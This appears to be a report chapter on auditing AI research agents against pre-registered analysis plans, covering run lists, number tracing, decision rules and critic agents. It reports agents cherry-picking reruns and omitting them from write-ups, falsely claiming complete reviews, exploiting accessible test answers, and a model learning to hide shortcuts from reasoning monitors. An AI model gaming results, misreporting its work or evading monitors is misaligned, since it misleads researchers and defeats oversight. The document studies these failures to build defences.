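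Suppose three tests in a row give p = 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05. Their e-values are 2.5, 5 and about 2.24, and the product is about 28, so the agent can stop and report support. If the third p-value had been 0.64, the product would have fallen from 12.5 to about 7.8, and the agent would have needed more evidence. The drawback of this flexibility is that a single test would need p ≤ 0.0006 to pass by itself, which is much stricter than the Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests.

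The method still depends on a complete record, because an agent that leaves out the third test can still report 12.5. Each p-value must also be valid given the results that came before it. New data can meet this condition, but repeated analyses of one dataset generally don't. If the agent in the invented trial ran 12 nearly identical regressions and each gave p = 0.04, multiplying the e-values would give about 60,000, although the trial contains no more evidence than one of those regressions. POPPER's approach therefore works well for a series of distinct experiments but poorly for many specifications of the same test. Wei and colleagues note that CONFIRM instead fixes one plan for observational data before computing anything.

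### A fixed list of expected runs

Many computational studies consist of repeated runs of a simulation or training program, and an agent can bias the result by leaving some runs out. Suppose a study compares two methods with 12 runs each. Method A averages 75 points. Method B scores 80 in eight runs and crashes in the other four. B's average is five points higher than A's if the agent leaves out the crashed runs, but only about 53 if each crash counts as zero.

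The list of expected runs in a study contract keeps crashed runs in the record but doesn't specify how to score them. Waks and Glocker also require the planner to fix a rule for scoring missing results in advance. Without that rule, an agent could list every crash and still choose the scoring that suits its conclusion.

Retries need the same treatment. If a run passes by luck 30% of the time and the agent gets three attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 66%. A retry is legitimate after a power cut, but it should appear as a second attempt at the same run instead of a new run. The contract also has to specify which attempt counts. In Pakhomov and colleagues' study, the team could repeat only a whole block of related runs, and only the first complete attempt counted.

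The team's records are an example of full reporting. Of the 4,320 planned runs in the follow-up experiment, the team analysed 4,068, never collected 189 and permanently excluded 63. The excluded runs made up seven blocks. Five were incomplete because a model provider refused the requests, one because of another model error and one because of a forced restart. In the main experiments, the team counted running out of steps as an ordinary outcome and hitting the spending limit as missing data. When the spending limit stopped some runs of one model, the team checked that the losses fell about equally on the two kinds of record being compared. That check is worth copying because uneven losses can create a false difference.

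*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which covers coding agents for automated research, includes similar rules in a sample project that compares methods for training models. The agent must keep runs that diverge or produce invalid numbers, and it may not drop failed seeds or rescale the average to leave them out. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so dropping failed seeds amounts to selecting the runs that went well by chance.

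### The best of many near-identical runs

Agents in the InnovationEval evaluation did something similar with successful runs. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating almost identical training runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they then submitted the best result for each dataset.

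The transcripts show both agents recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups would have misled readers, although Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the agents' behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

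Little improvement remained once the researchers excluded the gains from reruns. Fable 5's method gave none. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's gave 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a recently published method. The evaluation covered only one task, so it can't show how often agents do this.

If ten runs differ only by random noise, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the results more. With four datasets and independent noise, the run with the best overall average would be only about 0.8 standard deviations too high, but taking the best run for each dataset would raise the average by the full 1.5. The resulting scores may not all come from the same run. A checker should therefore require a run identifier beside every reported score, because finding the score in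 the agent's files shows only that some run produced it.

Agents also mistake failed experiments for successes during the search itself. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of existing agent runs, including attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the experiments that agents read as improvements in that task, only 16% had beaten the run's best result so far, but later experiments built on 91%. In a chip-design task, the corresponding figures were 29% and 52%. An agent can therefore end up with a method that rests on several gains that weren't real, without intending to mislead anyone.

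A fixed list of runs would be too restrictive for open-ended searches like these, but it suits the final comparison. In the sample rules from *The Agentic Scientist*, the agent may search freely until it freezes its chosen method. The final evaluation then retrains that method from scratch, without any checkpoints from the search, on test conditions that stayed sealed until the freeze. Luck that helped the method win the search will not, on average, help it again.

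## Checking the written report against the plan and the computed results

An agent can run the planned analysis on the right data and still write a misleading report. It can copy a number from the wrong run, draw a conclusion that the decision rule doesn't allow, or leave out a planned outcome. A checker therefore has to compare the text with both the plan and the logged results.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

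In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues investigated why so many numbers in papers written by AI agents lack support. They used the files from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge had failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity, mostly because the text did not match the work. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Hard-coded values accounted for very few of the failures.

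Two members of the team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Among the other 211, 158 had a proper source, 47 matched only a result for something else, and six appeared nowhere in the available files. The sample deliberately included many numbers likely to be sound, so these counts do not give an overall error rate. After correcting for the sampling, the team estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values with the wrong source.

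| Error | Number in the paper | Where the value actually occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | 0.9992, as the new method's accuracy | The run of the baseline method |
| Wrong statistic | 0.045, as an error rate | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong condition | 0.144, as the control condition's error | Another arm of the experiment |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three seeds | The result for one seed |
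| Unrelated line | 1.57, as a cost multiplier | A log line recording a time of 1.57 seconds |

The 81% figure may understate invention. When the team altered numbers slightly, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. So an invented number could match by chance and count as having the wrong source, as may have happened with the 1.57. But some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, or seemed to be calculations the agent never saved. The other patterns in the table look more like careless copying than invention, though either would mislead a reader.

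### Tracing a number to its source

The obvious check is to search the agent's files for each reported number, but this accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The team's own checker, which uses no language model, also compares the words around the number with the label of each matching result. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the label, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|).

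If the sentence has 12 relevant words, the label has four, and three words appear in both, the score is 3/(√13 · √12), or about 0.24. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different values as decoys. It certifies the number only if the number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38, and certified the reported value. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

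The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) had the right source. But it certified only about a third of the correctly sourced numbers, and most of the numbers it left uncertified also had the right source. A failure to certify is therefore only a reason to check the number.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognized 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. In the data that the team had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were properly sourced. A sensible approach is to let the checker certify the numbers it can and have a language model sort the rest for a person to review.

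Copying errors are simpler to prevent than to catch. A script can insert the numbers into the report directly from labelled result files, so the agent never copies them itself. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), Alfaqeeh's team proposes going further and recording a claim's evidence, the step that introduced the claim and the check that accepted it. To limit the work, only selected claims would get this full record, and most files would get just an identifier and a hash. The team says this is so far a design without a working checker.

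### A list of claims for the invented trial

A report on a planned analysis is easier to check than an open-ended research paper, because the contract names the results in advance. The check has five steps:

1. List every number and factual statement in the report, including the title and summary.
2. Link each one to a logged output, identified by its run and field.
3. Recompute the number from the data or from more basic results.
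4. Apply the decision rule with a program.
5. Compare the program's verdict with the conclusion in the text.

In the invented trial, the p-value should link to the planned Welch's test, and the checker can recompute it from each arm's size, mean and standard deviation. Suppose the agent also ran a one-sided test, so the log contains both p = 0.074 and p = 0.037. If the report gave 0.037 as the trial's result, a simple search of the log would find that number, but the report would fail at the second step because 0.037 comes from a test outside the contract.

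Statements without numbers need links too. "We analysed all participants" should link to a row count, and "we ran no other tests" should link to the log of statistical calls. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in most of their reports on those runs they hid this or claimed a complete review.

### Requiring evidence before accepting a claim

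*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that rejects an agent's claim of success unless certain evidence exists. Before the run, an approval gate checks that the task's contract names the run, the required files and the measures of success, with no placeholders. After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow, a program for recording experiments, to confirm that the run exists, has finished and has saved the required files.

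Chen tested three versions on eight small machine-learning tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks and had the required evidence for none. Chen reports a false-claim rate of 25% with the verification gate alone and 0% with both gates. With both, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The gates added about 8% to the running time.

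The drop from 25% to 0% is misleading. According to Chen's description of the two tasks behind the 25%, the verification gate had already rejected both claims. The approval gate therefore prevented wasted runs but did not stop any false claims that would otherwise have got through. The version without gates was also not required to log evidence, which makes its total failure less surprising. Chen designed the tasks and ran each one once per version, and two of the paper's tables give different counts, five and six, for the tasks the middle version verified.

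EviBound would also miss most misattributed numbers. It checks a measure's value only if the contract requires it, and then only against a range. Chen's example accepts any loss (a measure of a model's error) between 0 and 5. A similar rule for the invented trial might accept any p-value between 0 and 1, including the 0.037 from the wrong test. Requiring evidence helps, but someone still has to trace each number to its source.

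### Running the decision rule as code

The contract's decision rule can run as a short program. For the invented trial, it needs only four lines:

```
if p or difference is missing:         "no verdict"
else if p <= 0.05 and difference < 0:  "lowers symptoms"
else if p <= 0.05 and difference > 0:  "raises symptoms"
else:                                  "no difference shown"
```

The first line is needed because a failed test in Python may return NaN (an undefined number) as its p-value, and comparing NaN with 0.05 gives "false". Without that line, a failed test would produce the verdict "no difference shown". The program should also use the unrounded p-value, since 0.0504 is not significant but becomes 0.05 when rounded to two decimal places.

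This program should run outside the agent, because a fixed program returns the same verdict however someone words the request. Under a confirmatory prompt, Claude Code changed its verdicts far more than its estimates, and a rule in its plan did not stop it. Liu found that one added sentence about earlier research could have a similar effect on forecasting agents. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 61% of datasets when told that previous studies pointed to a real signal, and in 32% of the same datasets when told that success was very unlikely. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 87% and 34%.

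### When the facts hold but the tone changes

A report can state the right verdict and still mislead readers. Balani and Panda (2026) measured changes in fact and tone separately in *Reporting Under Pressure*. They wrote four summaries of results from an invented experiment: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by a confounder, a null result from a large sample, and a null result from a sample too small to settle the question.

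A language model interpreted each summary under four instructions. One was neutral, one asked for complete honesty, one demanded brutal criticism and one asked for the most persuasive case that the results were significant. None asked for a false statement. The model answered 30 times for each combination of summary and instruction, giving 480 responses. A second model compared each response with the correct interpretation and judged whether the facts had changed and whether the tone had changed. The paper does not name either model.

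Each cell gives the percentage of responses with a factual change, then the percentage with a change of tone.

| Results | Neutral | Honest | Critical | Significance-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Confounded effect | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| Null, large sample | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| Null, small sample | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

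Three combinations produced 80 of the 88 factual changes. Under the critical instruction, the model dismissed a real effect, for instance by treating its consistency as suspicious. The 100% in the bottom row is more surprising. When asked to look for significance in the small sample, the model usually declined to claim an effect but described an inconclusive result as a convincing null. Tone changed much more widely. With the large null result, for example, the significance-seeking instruction never changed the facts but changed the tone in 90% of responses.

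The exact percentages deserve caution because each row depends on a single summary, and the instructions were more extreme than most users would write. The judge also often marked a response as both factually changed and changed in tone only, though the second label was meant only for responses with correct facts. The large null result is mostly free of that overlap, and it shows that checking the facts alone can miss a slanted report.

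### Which conclusions pass

The invented trial's planned analysis gave a difference of −0.80 points (95% interval −1.68 to 0.08, p ≈ 0.074). The program returns "no difference shown" for this result, so the trial did not support the hypothesis that the treatment lowers symptoms.

| Conclusion in the report | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial did not show a difference in symptoms at week 12 (p = 0.074)." | Pass | It matches the program's verdict |
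| "The treatment arm scored 0.80 points lower, but the difference was not significant." | Pass | It gives the estimate and the correct verdict |
| "The treatment lowered symptoms by 0.80 points (p = 0.074)." | Fail | The numbers are right but the claim is not |
| "The reduction in symptoms was marginally significant." | Fail | The rule has no such verdict |
| "The treatment significantly lowered symptoms (p = 0.037)." | Fail | The p-value comes from an unplanned test |
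| "The treatment has no effect on symptoms." | Fail | The interval includes a reduction of 1.68 points |
| "A longer trial should confirm the benefit." | Fail | It assumes a benefit that the trial did not show |
| "The treatment was well tolerated and helped women most." | Fail | It omits the planned result and features a subgroup |

A program can catch some of the bad phrasings with a word list. *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years* (Otte, Vinkers and colleagues, 2022) searched for 505 phrases that authors use for results just short of significance, and found at least one in almost 9% of the trials. The most common was "marginally significant", and "a strong trend" was also frequent. But the list also includes "failed to reach statistical significance", which is an accurate description of p = 0.074. The program should therefore flag matching sentences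 for someone to read, rather than fail the report automatically.

Another test is to show a reader only the conclusion and ask what it means. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026), language models judged whether 250 cancer trials had met their main goal. OpenAI's o1 was right for 92% of the trials when given only the conclusion of the abstract, and for 97% when given the title and full abstract. From the conclusion alone, it wrongly classed ten unsuccessful trials as successful. Six of those conclusions left out the main outcome, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed the main outcome with secondary ones. The other two praised the better arm without making clear that it was the control.

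For the invented trial, a checker could give a fresh model only the conclusion, tell it which arm received the treatment, and ask which of the rule's verdicts the text conveys. If the model answers "lowers symptoms", the agent should rewrite the conclusion. This test is better suited to detecting misleading emphasis than a word list is, but an older model's 92% accuracy on published trials doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other kinds of report.

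### Missing and unplanned outcomes

The last row of the table shows why the checker also has to look for what is missing. Waks and Glocker gave 18 AI reviewers a set of results that lacked a required file, without showing them the contract. Only one flagged the problem, whereas nearly all noticed contradictions within other sets of results. Many abstained, which was reasonable without the contract.

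With a contract, the checker compares the list of planned outcomes with the list of reported ones. Every planned outcome must appear in the report, even if it was not significant, and anything else must be labelled as unplanned. The invented trial has one planned outcome, the symptom score at week 12. The report can include a result for week 6 or for women as long as it labels the result exploratory and keeps it out of the main conclusion.

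Outcomes written in free text are harder to match. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, used language models to compare the outcomes in the first and latest versions of 150 trial records on ClinicalTrials.gov. Their method found 96% of the outcomes that had disappeared (195 of 203) and 98% of the added outcomes (422 of 431). With GPT-4o, checking each trial took about a minute and a half and cost $0.30.

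The method was also right in 95% of the cases where it reported a change in an outcome's definition. However, 84% of the matched outcomes had changed, often only by gaining detail, so reporting a change every time would have been right 84% of the time. The results for missing and added outcomes are more useful here, though the team compared two versions of a registry entry, which are more alike than a plan and a finished paper.

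### Comparing a registration with a paper

RegCheck, a free tool from Cummins and colleagues, compares a registration with a paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or main outcome. The software finds the most relevant passages in both documents, and a language model classifies each item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. It assesses each item separately so that a mistake about the hypothesis doesn't affect how it classifies the statistics. RegCheck's report links each classification to the original passages so a person can check it quickly.

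The team illustrates this with 11 items from an imaginary diabetes trial. Five match the plan and three deviate from it. The trial's paper replaces the average change in blood sugar with the share of patients below a threshold, excludes patients at a kidney-function score of 45 instead of 30, and includes 212 participants instead of 300. The paper explains the smaller sample, so RegCheck's "deviation" label also covers changes that a paper discloses. For the other three items, the tool finds too little evidence to decide. One is a secondary outcome that it cannot find in the paper and flags for the user to look for elsewhere. For an agent's report, where the checker has every file, a missing planned outcome should count as a failure.

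Cummins and colleagues do not yet guarantee RegCheck's accuracy. In their own tests it caught changes that team members had missed, but a formal comparison with human raters is still under way. Human raters also disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the team wants RegCheck to agree with them as closely as they agree with one another.

RegCheck has a more basic limit for work done by agents, because it compares the plan only with the written report. If the agent ran a one-sided test but wrote that it ran the planned two-sided one, the plan and the report would match. RegCheck is therefore most useful for published studies whose code and logs are unavailable. Its developers are working on an extension that compares the planned analysis with the code.

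## How well critic agents find deviations

A critic agent is a second LLM agent that reviews the first one's work. It can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a weak excuse for switching tests. But the share of deviations it finds depends heavily on which records it receives and what its instructions count as a fault. A critic can also raise its detection rate simply by flagging more runs, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms.

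### Judging a study without its plan

The missing-file test from the previous section was part of a larger experiment. Waks and Glocker gave critics a study's files but not its approved plan. They wrote eight small study packages and made a faulty copy of each. In August 2026, 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged all 16 packages one at a time. A model could call a package faulty or clean, or abstain.

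| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the approved and executed versions differ | 18 |
| The compared methods got unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| The claim goes beyond the study's own data | 17 |
| The files for reconstructing the study are incomplete | 17 |
| The executed work differs from the approved work | 16 |
| A file does not match its recorded hash | 16 |
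| Nothing states how the data were split | 2 |
| A required result is missing | 1 |

The models flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases. They flagged 101 of the 108 cases involving the first six faults, which left signs in the package itself. They flagged three of the 36 involving the last two, which a reader would need the plan to notice because it showed what should have been there.

No model called a faulty package clean. In the 40 faulty cases they did not flag, the models abstained 32 times and failed to give a usable answer eight times. They raised only one false alarm in 144 clean cases, but they called only 74 of them clean and abstained on 63. A user who waited for a critic's approval would not get it in about half of the clean cases.

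A rule-based checker that had the plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Waks and Glocker caution that this is not a fair comparison of programs and models, because the two had different information and tasks. The checker also had a rule written for each package's fault. The critics were told to look for missing splits and missing results, among other defects. But they were also told to abstain if the package contained too little information, which may have discouraged them from flagging omissions. The team has not yet tested critics and programs when both have the plan.

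Critics can find omissions if they get the right material and a specific question. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes a test with 11 flaws planted in short, invented policy evaluations. A critic that worked from retrieved passages caught eight, with no false alarms, and abstained on three omissions. When it got the full text for each assumption it checked, it caught all 11. An excerpt can't show that something is missing from the rest of a document. For a pre-registered analysis, the critic should therefore have the full contract and record, and answer a separate question about each field.

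Critics given both the instructions and the code also find deviations of the kind a contract is meant to prevent. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), critics checked the reference solutions of a benchmark for agents. They found one solution that silently dropped some genes before computing a correlation, and another that adjusted for sex although the instructions never mentioned it. The best single model identified 13 of 24 problems that human experts had already corrected.

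### What logs add

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to logs and code helps a critic detect faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects by AI research systems, half of which had the fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Each table cell gives the percentage of faulty projects the model caught, followed by the percentage of projects without the fault that it wrongly flagged.

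| Fault | Paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67 / 52 | 87 / 42 |
| Leaking test data into training | 47 / 56 | 83 / 22 |
| Using a misleading measure | 42 / 44 | 76 / 29 |
| Reporting the best of many results | 32 / 25 | 67 / 27 |
| All four | 47 / 44 | 78 / 30 |

When the critic saw only the paper, it was barely more likely to flag a faulty project than a sound one. The fourth fault is the closest to specification search, and giving the critic the logs and code doubled the detection rate for this fault with almost no extra false alarms. The critic still wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, so a current one might do better. But the team planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs, and these may be easier to find than natural ones.

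### Reasoning, results and other agents' alarms

Transcripts often include the agent's written reasoning, where agents sometimes describe taking a shortcut. A critic can use such an admission as a lead, but its absence is poor evidence that the agent behaved well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

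A critic that searched the agent's reasoning for admissions of shortcuts would have reported an improvement while the behaviour got worse. Critics should judge the code, the statistical calls and the outputs. Developers who want the reasoning to remain informative should also avoid training agents not to mention shortcuts in it.

Other agents' opinions can also mislead a critic. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor reviewed the work of chains of Claude agents and was told that a defect might or might not exist. The auditor blamed someone in 62.6% of cases where no defect existed but an agent had raised a false alarm, compared with only 40.4% of cases where there was a real defect. It almost never made an accusation unless another agent had made it first. A critic should therefore record its own verdict before it sees anyone else's. The original request may also sway a critic,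 as it may have swayed the auditor in Bertran's experiment.

A critic that chooses which result to report can cause the problem it should detect. Luo and colleagues studied two systems, each with a built-in judge that compares experiments and has access to their test scores. They reversed the test scores within sets of five experiments, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2's judge never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. For a pre-registered analysis, the contract, not the critic, should determine which result the agent reports.

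### What counts as a violation

Even with complete records, a critic's results depend on its definition of a fault. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, define 14 types of research-integrity violation, from passing off known ideas as new to fabricating citations. Four are especially relevant to a pre-registered analysis:

- **Constraint violation:** breaking an explicit limit on data, tools, time or method.
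- **Result fabrication:** reporting a result or an experiment that no real run produced.
- **Selective reporting:** leaving out completed results that are unfavourable.
- **Outcome-dependent design change:** changing the method, data or criteria after seeing results, in a way that favours the outcome. Disclosing the change does not make it pre-registered.

Their critic consists of two agents that run on models from different companies. The first reads the transcript in segments, answers 22 questions about each segment and proposes violations, citing line numbers as evidence. The second checks each proposal, then reads the whole transcript for anything the first missed. A fixed program makes sure that the first agent covers every segment and that the line numbers and quoted figures are real.

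To test the critic, 17 AI researchers annotated 60 runs, which averaged almost 800 steps. Of the critic's findings, 87.1% matched a violation that a person had marked (its precision, P), and it found 83.3% of the marked violations (its recall, R). The usual summary of the two is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which gives 85.2%. The score falls to 72.5% if the critic must also assign the same type as the annotator.

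The second agent found many of the violations in its final read, when it looked again for omissions. Without those additions, recall would have been 38.9% instead of 83.3%, and precision would have been only slightly higher, at 93.2%. Replacing the second agent's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna lowered recall by 28.9 percentage points.

These results are strong, but they measure agreement with annotators who used the critic's definitions and had helped refine them while working on the same 60 runs. Another language model also decided which findings matched which annotations.

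Siow and colleagues then ran the critic on 300 other runs and found violations in 299, with an average of 13 per run. The critic was instructed to let a concern stand even if it was minor, the attempt failed or the agent admitted it, so a violation does not make a run worthless. Two types, misdescribing work the agent had done and overstating a result, made up 57.6% of the findings. In one example, an agent repeated its model selection on 40 random resamples of the data and reported that its core models were selected more than 90% of the time. That was true of only one, which appeared in 38 resamples, while two others appeared in 25 and 22. This error is much less serious than inventing an experiment.

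The team also left agents opportunities to break the rules so that it could observe violations. It stored the test answers where agents could open them and told the agents not to use them to develop their methods. It also set time and computing limits that the software did not enforce. Agents exploited the test data or the scoring program in 48.3% of runs on tasks with an automatic score.

If nearly every run contains a violation, a yes-or-no judgment of a whole run is useless, and there are almost no clean runs for measuring false alarms. An audit against a contract needs a narrower definition of a violation. The critic should name the field the agent departed from and state whether the report disclosed the change and whether the change could alter the verdict. In the invented trial, for example, the switch to Student's test does not change the verdict, but the one-sided test can.

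### Fixed gates against model judges

In CONFIRM, the brain-imaging system, fixed rules called gates decide whether an agent may report a claim. Wei and colleagues built a benchmark of 489 claims to compare the gates with other ways of deciding. It includes 150 deliberately flawed claims:

- 42 compare groups scanned mostly at different sites, so that differences between sites can look like differences between groups.
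- 42 report the best of many tests without correcting for the number.
- 42 use shuffled diagnoses.
- 21 have samples that are too small.
- 3 report effects that fail to replicate.

All the methods received the same evidence. The table gives the percentage of claims that each one accepted.

| Method | Flawed claims (150) | Claims the literature supports (31) | Claims it does not support (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
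| Fixed rule based on effect size and power | 38 | 65 | 40 |
| Single LLM judge | 29 | 55 | 20 |
| p < 0.05 in every dataset | 28 | 52 | 13 |
| Panel of three LLM critics | 23 | 48 | 13 |
| CONFIRM, loosest standard | 3 | 61 | 40 |
| CONFIRM, middle standard | 1 | 48 | 13 |
| CONFIRM, strictest standard | 0 | 48 | 13 |

Nearly all of the gates' large advantage over the critics in the first column comes from one kind of flaw. The published percentages imply that the panel of critics accepted 33 of the 42 claims with mismatched sites and only about one of the other 108 flawed claims. The critics had figures showing that site was associated with the groups being compared, but usually accepted the claim anyway. CONFIRM has a gate for this problem. When the team removed that gate, the strictest standard accepted 24% of the flawed claims instead of none.

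Wei and colleagues designed the flaws to violate particular gates, so the near-zero rates mainly confirm that the gates work as intended. The last column is a fairer test because nobody built those claims to fit the gates. On those claims, the strictest standard did no better than the panel, although 15 claims can reveal only a large difference.

The gates also withheld many claims that may be true. On a larger set of 51 claims that the literature supports, the strictest standard withheld 59%. Of the withheld claims, 87% had failed to replicate in a second dataset. The data may have been too weak to show a real effect, or the literature may be wrong.

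A foreseeable fault should have its own rule, because a critic may see the evidence and still accept the claim. Adding the strictest gates to the panel of critics reduced the flawed claims it accepted from 23% to zero, and the panel still accepted every literature-supported claim it had accepted before.

### Faults that rules miss and faults that critics miss

Nobody can write a rule for every fault in advance. Dong tested fixed checks and critic agents on the same material. The system runs the fixed checks first, then has a critic agent from a different company read the work.

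One experiment used 74 faulty reports on small scientific programs. In 49 cases, the report, results file and log disagreed somewhere, and the fixed checks caught them all. In the other 25, Dong had written the same wrong value into all three files, so every number matched its source and the fixed checks caught none. The critic flagged 23 of these 25, usually after working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. In two of the 23, the critic flagged the report because of its own miscalculation.

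Critics can do such calculations only for small programs. Rerunning the code is a better check for larger programs. However, Dong's reruns missed four faults because the true values were near zero and the comparison ignored small absolute differences.

Another experiment used 280 tables of 120 rows each, 140 of which had a planted fault. A program written from the data's documentation caught 92 of the faulty tables, the critic caught 65, and together they caught 112. The program flagged no clean tables and the critic flagged four. The critic was good at noticing values that made no sense together. For example, it argued that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have a mean radius of 1.6 picometres, and the planted fault was a change of units. But it caught none of the 20 tables with a shuffled outcome column and none of the 20 with duplicated rows, so it would probably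 miss the version of the invented trial in which an agent enters half of the participants twice.

False alarms depended strongly on how the task was described to the critic. In a third experiment, the critic read programs that each carried out one step of a research problem. When the task description gave the whole problem, the critic flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the description named the step, the critic flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but it also caught fewer of the faulty ones (72.8%, down from 87.7%). Some of the false alarms may have been real faults, because the benchmark's tests contain errors. Dong cites a study by Chelate and Heuer that also found high false-alarm rates. In that study, AI reviewers found planted flaws almost every time but flagged 17% to 50% of correct statistical scripts.

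### Reading the same work again

A user can run a critic several times and investigate anything that it flags at least once. Dong tried this on 110 short programs with natural bugs that had survived a first set of tests. One run caught 10.7% of them, and eight runs together caught 30.0%. Eight independent runs would have caught about 60%. The eight runs also flagged 16.0% of correct programs at least once. Twenty runs using three families of models caught 48.2% of the buggy programs but flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

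Combining models helps more when they notice different problems. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, five models together identified 20 of the 24 known problems, while the best single model identified 13. Running one model repeatedly can add cost without finding more. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a critic searched for flaws by querying prediction models. It examined each flawed model three times and found the planted flaw in all three runs or in none.

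More readings also can't make up for a vague plan. Of the 57 bugs that the first three model families all missed, two AI raters judged that 44 involved behaviour the program's specification left undefined. An analysis plan that leaves a choice open causes the same problem.

### Planting faults to test a critic

Published detection rates come from other tasks, models and instructions, so anyone who relies on a critic should test it on their own kind of analysis. For the invented trial, a test could go as follows:

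1. Collect correct runs and have a person confirm that they follow the contract.
2. Copy some of them and plant one fault in each copy, such as a one-sided test, 40 missing participants or an unreported second analysis. Rerun the altered script so that the log and results are realistic.
3. Leave other runs clean, but include harmless variations, such as a new file path, a logged rerun after a crash or a properly labelled robustness check.
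4. Freeze the critic's model, instructions and rule for flagging a run.
5. Show it the runs one at a time in random order, without revealing how many are faulty.
6. Count a detection only if the critic names the planted fault, and read every flag on a clean run.

Freezing the instructions matters because small edits can change the results. In one of Dong's comparisons, adding a sentence that told the critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The added sentence may also have increased false alarms.

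The last step guards against mistakes by the person who built the test. Dong's critic flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, and eight of those flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. For the same reason, a panel judges each flag on the clean copies of real papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026).

That study also shows why the test should count false alarms per clean run. It measured them as a share of all flags on clean papers. With more structured instructions, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms on machine-learning papers (nine, down from 12), but their share rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69.

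The planted faults should vary in size as well as kind. The critic of clinical prediction models missed only one of 24 planted flaws, the smallest of the reversed effects, while a fixed script found all 24. Natural faults can be harder to find than planted ones. Dong's critic caught 23 of 25 planted fabrications but only about a tenth of the natural bugs in a single reading, although that set of bugs was a difficult one.

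### How many planted faults are enough

A perfect score on a small test leaves room for a substantial miss rate. If a critic misses a share m of faults, the chance that it catches all of n independent faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A checker that misses none of 60 planted faults could still have a miss rate as high as about 5%. Waks and Glocker's rule-based checker missed none of eight, so its miss rate could be as high as about 31%. Lowering this upper limit to 1% takes about 300 planted faults without a miss. The same calculation applies to false alarms on clean runs.

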